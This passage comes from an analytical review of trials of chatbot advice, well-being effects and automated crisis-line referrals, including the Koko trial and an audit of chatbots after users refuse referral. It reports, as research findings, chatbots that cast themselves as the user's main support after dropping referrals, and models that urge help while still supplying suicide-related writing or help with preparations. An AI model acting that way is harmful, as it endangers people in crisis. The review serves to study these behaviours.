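Neither group shows what people would have done without any advice. Someone worried about their sleep might have cut down on coffee regardless. A future study could have a chatbot write suggestions for each participant's problem but show them to only half of the participants. Weeks later, the researchers would ask both halves whether they had done the things suggested for them. The difference between the halves would estimate how much seeing the advice changed behaviour, although it would still rely on self-reports.

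The published rates are also hard to reconcile. Overall, 75.6% of people reported following the advice, but the rates by topic were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers, and too few people discussed anything else to raise the average that far. The overall figure may leave out people who said they had received no advice. If so, the comparison with the hobby group is not strictly intention-to-treat, and it may have excluded more people from the hobby group, where advice was less common.

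### Personal information and safety instructions

When the chatbot had personal information about participants, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, and this was one of seven effects the researchers tested among the advice groups, so it could be due to chance. A small effect would be unsurprising, since even the chatbot without this information had a description of the problem and could gather more detail during the 20-minute conversation. Chatbots that can draw on months of conversations might have a larger effect.

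The safety instructions had no reliable effect on whether people reported following the advice, though the trial could have missed a small effect. This comparison also splits the advice groups in half, so its margin of error should be about the same, roughly four points either way.

The safety instructions also did not detectably reduce harmful messages, but there were few to prevent. The researchers reviewed the messages that the second model had flagged and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

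It is unclear whether a safety instruction should make people follow advice more or less. Ideally, they would follow good advice as often as before and bad advice less often. The filter removed nearly all the bad advice, so the trial could test only whether people still followed good advice. The result is mildly reassuring, since people weren't noticeably less likely to follow the more cautious chatbot's advice.

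The researchers also told all participants to treat the advice with caution, a warning similar to the notices about checking a chatbot's answers. Most participants said they followed the advice anyway. The trial can't show whether the warning made a difference, because every group received it.

Luettgau and colleagues warn that people did not become more careful when more was at stake, citing the more than 60% who reported following even high-stakes advice. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a language model rated the stakes of the most important suggestion in each conversation, while participants reported whether they had followed the advice they were given. Someone encouraged to change careers might have said yes after updating their CV. People were also estimated to be slightly less likely to follow advice at higher stakes, though the interval only just included zero (−0.17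 to 0.01).

### From intention to reported action

Straight after the conversation, participants rated how much they intended to follow the advice. Each extra point multiplied the odds of later reporting that they had followed it by about 1.9. For someone with a 76% chance of reporting this, a rating one point higher would raise the chance to about 86%, and one point lower would reduce it to about 62%.

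After the researchers accounted for intention, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not help predict whether participants followed it. This fits Turner and colleagues' review of technology-acceptance studies. Finding advice valuable may still matter if it strengthens the intention to follow it. Participants were also slightly more likely to report following advice that was more surprising.

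Luettgau and colleagues do not report how many people intended to follow the advice, so we can't tell how many failed to do what they intended. In Sheeran's review of health behaviours, only about half of the people who intended to act did so. In this trial, three-quarters of everyone in the advice groups said they had acted on the advice, whether or not they had intended to. Either the advice was unusually easy to follow or the question made it unusually easy for people to say they had followed it.

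The link between intention and action may also look stronger than it is, because people reported both themselves. People who said they would follow the advice may not have wanted to admit that they hadn't.

### Whether people were better off

The researchers combined 90 questions on subjects such as mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and relationships into one well-being score. The table shows differences in how much this score changed from before the conversation, with 95% intervals in brackets. One unit is roughly one standard deviation.

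| Comparison | Just after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice groups minus hobby group | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with personal information minus hobby group | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followers minus non-followers, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers minus non-followers, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

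Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that receiving advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but this is true only in comparison with people who had just spent 20 minutes talking about something they enjoy. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and well-being was roughly back to where it started. The interval rules out a lasting advantage of more than about 0.04 standard deviations, a fifth of what is conventionally called a small effect.

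The advice groups were more likely to say they had acted, but they were no better off than the hobby group. A company that measured only how many people followed its chatbot's advice would have missed this.

Following the advice may still have helped. Most of the hobby group also reported following advice, so the share who did differed by only 16 percentage points between the two groups. Even if following advice improved well-being by 0.11, that difference would have raised the average by only about 0.02, which is too little for the trial to detect. The well-being score is also so broad that someone who solved a sleep problem might answer only a few of the 90 questions differently. Asking people directly whether the problem they chose had improved would help.

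People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but they were already ahead just after the conversation, before they had time to act on it. Some of their advantage must therefore have another cause. They may have enjoyed the conversation more, or been readier to make changes in their lives. Luettgau and colleagues rightly decline to treat the difference as an effect of the advice.

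Participants also rated whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better. People who said they had followed advice gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who said they hadn't. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the question makes little sense to someone who followed nothing. The advice groups' ratings were no higher than the hobby group's.

The control group also helped in judging harm. By the follow-up, about 6–8% of people had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or had become noticeably worse. The rates were similar in all nine groups, including the hobby control group, so these changes were probably ordinary fluctuation rather than an effect of the advice.

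One conversation may be too little to affect well-being for weeks, but a longer trial was not much more encouraging. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the AI tried to befriend the user, while others were cold and formal. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The friendlier versions also improved people's mood after conversations, but made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health after a month. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss politics.

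An app designed for the purpose may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among students. In an intention-to-treat comparison, loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster in the app group, which also reported more positive feelings than the control group.

### Checking what people did

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered what they did or given the answers they thought the researchers expected. Other records could help, but each suits only some kinds of advice.

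| Record | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | A note each evening on whether the person spoke to their manager | It is still a self-report, and filling it in may remind people to act |
| Receipt or confirmation | A booked medical appointment or a submitted job application | It doesn't show that the person attended, and some people will have lost theirs |
| Device data | Sleep or step counts from a watch | It can't show whether someone apologised to their sister |

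Researchers would need to collect the same records from the control group.

A study of an exercise app shows how device data can change the conclusion. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 54 people to an app with an AI coach or the same app without AI. It collected data from their phones and watches for the four weeks of the study and the three months before it. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, and reported enjoying exercise more and believing more strongly that their activity was good for their health.

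People with the coach did not clearly exercise more than the other group, though, as measured by their devices. Both groups became more active, and the number of people reaching the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the coach with the increase. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Jörke and colleagues did not test whether the differences in the survey answers were statistically significant.

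People may also behave differently if they know that someone will check, so *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked participants for their chat histories only at the end. A trial of advice could similarly ask a random sample of the people who said they had followed it for evidence, without warning them beforehand. Not everyone who acted could provide evidence, but a few hundred checks might show whether false reports were more common in one group than in the other.

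A study can also include a small test of behaviour. Kirk and colleagues let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. People with friendlier versions of the AI had reported feeling sadder when conversations ended than people with colder versions, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but on average they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye. People may say goodbye only out of politeness, but the result is a reason not to rely on reported sadness alone.

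### Whether support works better for people who chose it

Participants in the advice trial chose a topic but not whether to receive advice, so the trial can't show whether advice works better for people who want it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied this question for emotional support. They asked American adults to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which they would be talking to. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another.

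The main analysis covers 944 people, of whom 65% had chosen the AI. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their five-minute conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did not score significantly higher on empathy or enjoyment. It did score higher on satisfaction, by 0.52 points compared with 1.22 among people who had chosen the AI, so the paper's title is slightly too strong.

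A language model coded the conversations and rated the AI as equally empathetic towards people who had chosen it and people who hadn't. The difference therefore seems to come from how people experienced the AI's messages rather than from the messages themselves.

This is evidence that acceptance can alter perceived effectiveness, but it doesn't show that persuading reluctant people to accept an AI would improve their experience. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people's conversation partners but not their preferences, and people who chose the AI already thought it less judgmental than a human and better at giving advice. The researchers also measured only how people felt about the conversation straight afterwards, so it is unknown whether those who wanted the AI benefited more in the long run.

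The same design would be useful for safety interventions such as the toxicity warnings on a phone keyboard. Researchers could ask users whether they want the warnings, switch them on for a random half regardless of their answer, and count the abusive messages each group sends. Making the warnings optional would lose little of their benefit if they worked only for people who wanted them, but much of it if they worked just as well for people who didn't.

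Experience can also change what people accept. Among people who talked to the AI, 67.7% had chosen it to begin with, and 70.1% said afterwards that they would choose an AI next time, a rise of about 2 points. Among people who talked to a human, the share choosing AI fell by about 17 points, from 62.2% to 45.5%. Shi and colleagues emphasise that contact with AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but most of the gap between the groups came from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger, perhaps because they found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected.

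A month-long study that the researchers ran with OpenAI provides stronger evidence of a shift towards AI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while among those assigned non-personal topics it hardly changed (20.2% to 19.0%).

However, the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. These probably included many who disliked it, so the increase might well have been smaller among everyone assigned to personal topics. The exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable, since random assignment alone would rarely produce a starting gap as large as 31.6% versus 20.2%. Shi and colleagues also point out that they asked people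 whom they would turn to for support, but did not track whom they actually turned to.

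## Referrals from an automated system to a crisis line

Someone in a suicidal crisis may need help within hours, so a follow-up survey can't wait a few weeks as it can for advice on sleep or work. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) therefore asked people within a day or so whether they had followed an automated referral. They ran the trial on Koko, an anonymous service whose users post about their problems and help one another see them differently. Morris co-founded Koko.

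### Two kinds of referral on Koko

Koko randomly assigned all 39,450 people who signed up between 10 August and 20 September 2017 to one of two versions of the service. Software scanned their posts for signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or abuse, and passed uncertain cases to human moderators. The software and moderators together flagged 1,580 people.

Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. In the control version, they then carried on using Koko. In the other version, a bot asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" About 22% chose "very likely" and also carried on using Koko. The rest saw a menu of five common reasons for not seeking help, each with a short reply. The most common choices were "I just want to chat" (53%) and not wanting the police called (43%). People who chose the second were told that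 fewer than 1% of calls lead to a visit from the emergency services.

Five hours later, Koko invited everyone to answer a follow-up survey asking whether they had tried any of the services. Half of those who responded answered within 11 hours and 12 minutes of seeing the list.

| | Plain referral | Referral plus exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 (41%) | 325 (42%) |
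| Said they had used a service | 130 | 159 |
| As a share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| As a share of everyone flagged | 16.1% | 20.5% |

Among people who answered, the exchange raised reported use by 9 percentage points (interval roughly 2 to 17). The researchers can't tell which part of the exchange caused this. Reading more of the replies didn't predict greater use, and being asked "how likely are you?" may have been enough to prompt some people.

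It is also unclear what people meant by trying a service, which could include just opening a website. For more than 40% of those who said they had tried one, the paper lists the service as unknown. Among people who had told the bot that they weren't in crisis, 41% later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had hidden a real crisis. Alternatively, some people may have said yes without contacting anyone.

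### What selective response could do to the result

Nearly 59% of flagged users never answered the follow-up, so the effect depends on how many of them used a service. Suppose 40% of non-respondents in the control group did, about the same share as among those who answered. If 33% of non-respondents in the intervention group also did, total use would have been equal in both groups and the exchange would have had no effect.

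This could have happened if the exchange made people who had called a helpline more willing to report it, or made people who had ignored the advice reluctant to open another message from the bot. The similar response rates don't rule this out, because different kinds of people could have responded in each group.

The last row of the table counts everyone who didn't respond as not having used a service. This halves the estimated effect but doesn't remove the bias, since it still counts service use only among people who chose to report. The researchers also estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly identical results. But Koko hadn't collected age, gender or location, so the estimates couldn't account for these or for anything that happened after the referral.

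The bias could also have hidden part of a real benefit, because people who spent the evening on the phone to a counsellor may not have wanted to answer a bot's questions afterwards. People Koko had classed as high-risk were slightly less likely to respond, although that difference could be due to chance.

About three-quarters of respondents rated the bot's help as good, with no significant difference between the groups, so a satisfaction survey would have given no reason to prefer the exchange. The trial did not measure later well-being, so it can't show whether the extra contacts made anyone safer.

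### What chatbots do after someone mentions suicide

Research on automated referrals is scarce. Of the 24 studies in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, only three examined messages sent to people whom a system or researcher had identified online as at risk. Studies of general chatbots mostly test the model's replies.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each referral, up to ten times. The first reply included a referral in 99.7% of conversations.

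Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. In all five pairs of older and newer chatbot versions, the newer one stopped sooner. But persistence alone is a poor measure of quality, because once the user had refused, Opus 5.5 asked about their safety in every reply and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2%.

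Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, the central question in Koko's exchange. The audit can't show whether asking would have helped, because no real person took part. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the helpline banners and other safeguards that an app may add.

OpenAI's own figures have a similar limit. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports the company's estimate that 1.2 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and its admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. This failure rate doesn't measure how many people contacted anyone after ChatGPT directed them to help.

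A count of referrals can also record a harmful reply as a success. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), a model may urge someone to seek support while still supplying suicide-related writing or helping with practical preparations for death.

### What is known about users

Some people seem to reach helplines through chatbots. The South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reports that people increasingly call India's Tele-MANAS helpline after talking to a chatbot, which sometimes suggested the call. The report doesn't count these callers, and some might have called anyway.

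Other evidence relies on people's memories. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Forty-two were satisfied with the conversation, and some said they had afterwards taken a positive step, such as talking to a friend. More than half had never tried a helpline. The survey had no comparison group and may have recruited people with unusually good experiences of AI.

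In a youth survey discussed on Crisis Now, 41% of those who used generative AI for their mental health did not report being encouraged to get professional help. This is compatible with the 99.7% in the audit, because most conversations about mental health don't involve suicide, and young people may have forgotten or skimmed past a referral.

Besides referring users to helplines, ChatGPT can alert a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user nominates another adult, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short alert that includes none of the chat.

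The announcement gives no figures on what users or their contacts did. Four months later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Even a precise adoption figure would show only how many people had nominated a contact. To learn whether the feature works, OpenAI would also need to know how many contacts got in touch after an alert, how soon, and whether this made the user feel better or worse.

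ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use, but the same announcement doesn't report how often people take one. OpenAI could measure this from its logs. It should count total use over the following days as well as whether people close the app, because someone who closes it may reopen it ten minutes later.

### When a referral puts people off

A person who has finally told someone about suicidal thoughts may take being given a crisis line number as a dismissal. One person surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues was frustrated by repeated referrals to helplines. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a briefing for a workshop of AI companies and mental health specialists, notes that many people conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear being taken to hospital against their will. It also criticises systems that display a crisis number and end the conversation, which may leave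 someone feeling abandoned.

Alerts to a trusted contact could make users less open in the same way. A user who regrets nominating their mother can remove her in the settings, but might instead word their messages more carefully. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She doubted that a bot could help them overcome their reluctance to reach out.

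The Koko trial suggests that addressing these objections is better than ceasing to refer people. Users who saw the exchange reported more use of crisis services and didn't rate the bot significantly worse. Among respondents who had said they were not likely to try the services, 43% still reported trying them. A first refusal may therefore be less final than refusals usually are in studies of health behaviour, though the exchange may have changed some of these people's minds.

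A chatbot can also make a referral and keep talking. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal. Continuing to talk addresses the complaint about being cut off, but it may make the helpline seem less necessary. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

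Neither the complaints nor the Koko trial can show whether referrals put off more people than they help. Complaints come from people who were annoyed, and every flagged Koko user received a referral, so the trial had no group without a referral.

### Why contacts and outcomes are hard to count

Helplines promise confidentiality, and many callers would hang up if they thought a technology company might learn about the call. A chatbot's developer can log a click on a phone number, but someone may click and then lose their nerve, or ring from another phone without clicking.

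The helplines' routine statistics can't show which callers came from a chatbot. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the agency responsible for 988, the national crisis line, measures its capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the time to answer.

A trial doesn't need to identify anyone because it only compares groups. Some crisis services ask people to text a keyword to a short number, so a chatbot could give each of two groups a different keyword, and the helpline could report the total for each. The totals would miss people who rang instead, but probably in both groups. Participants in the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their briefing proposed a neutral organisation to hold sensitive conversation data for researchers. That organisation could also combine these totals with follow-up surveys.

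A "warm handoff", in which a provider connects a person directly to further care, would be easier to count because the system makes the connection itself. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. It is unclear whether a chatbot can make a handoff feel warm.

Deaths and suicide attempts matter most, but even a very large trial might not detect a change in deaths. Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, is quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz as saying that three or four in a hundred high-risk people die by suicide over the next couple of years. Starting from 3.5%, a trial would need about 41,000 high-risk people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths. If the rate among users flagged by a chatbot were a tenth as high, it would need about 425,000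 per group. About 1,200 per group would be enough to detect a difference in contacts as large as the one on Koko (16.1% versus 20.5%).

### Control groups that still receive help

Few people would accept a trial that withheld helplines from half of its suicidal participants. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, so such a trial may also be illegal there. A trial could instead compare two forms of referral, because every participant would be referred to help and nobody yet knows which form is better.

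Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, used this design on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Around 3,800 people a month complete its anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of them have severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. According to the trial's 2022 registration, people with severe thoughts and little motivation to contact the helpline would receive either plain advice or an exchange about their reasons, much like Koko's.

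Such a trial still needs an ethical basis for experimenting on people in distress. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, but that is much weaker consent than agreeing to a particular experiment. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about such tests. Morris later took part in a similar experiment, *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), which tested a short exercise on social media. The news site Motherboard questioned him about that experiment.

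Asking for consent during a crisis would delay help and might frighten people away. A service could instead ask when people sign up, let them opt out, and have independent reviewers stop the trial early if one version of the message proves clearly worse. Giving everyone an untested message without ever checking whether it drives people away would also be hard to defend.

A company can also introduce a feature in stages, choosing at random which accounts or regions get it first. Those still waiting serve as a control group and get the feature later. The comparison ends once everyone has the feature, so this design suits effects that appear within weeks. OpenAI could have tested Trusted Contact this way when it began the rollout in May 2026.

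OpenAI could still run a trial by randomly inviting some users to nominate a contact. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the contact feature mentioned, and ChatGPT didn't mention it when a colleague opened a new account. Uninvited users could find the feature in the settings, so the trial wouldn't deny it to anyone.

The comparison would have to be intention-to-treat, counting everyone invited whether or not they nominated someone, because people who nominate someone probably have more support already. Suppose the invitation raised the share with a trusted contact from 2% to 12%, and a fifth of those extra people talked to someone during a crisis because they had a contact. Across the whole invited group, the share who talked to someone would rise by only two percentage points. Detecting that would take thousands of people who go through a crisis. Few services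 could recruit that many, but ChatGPT probably could.
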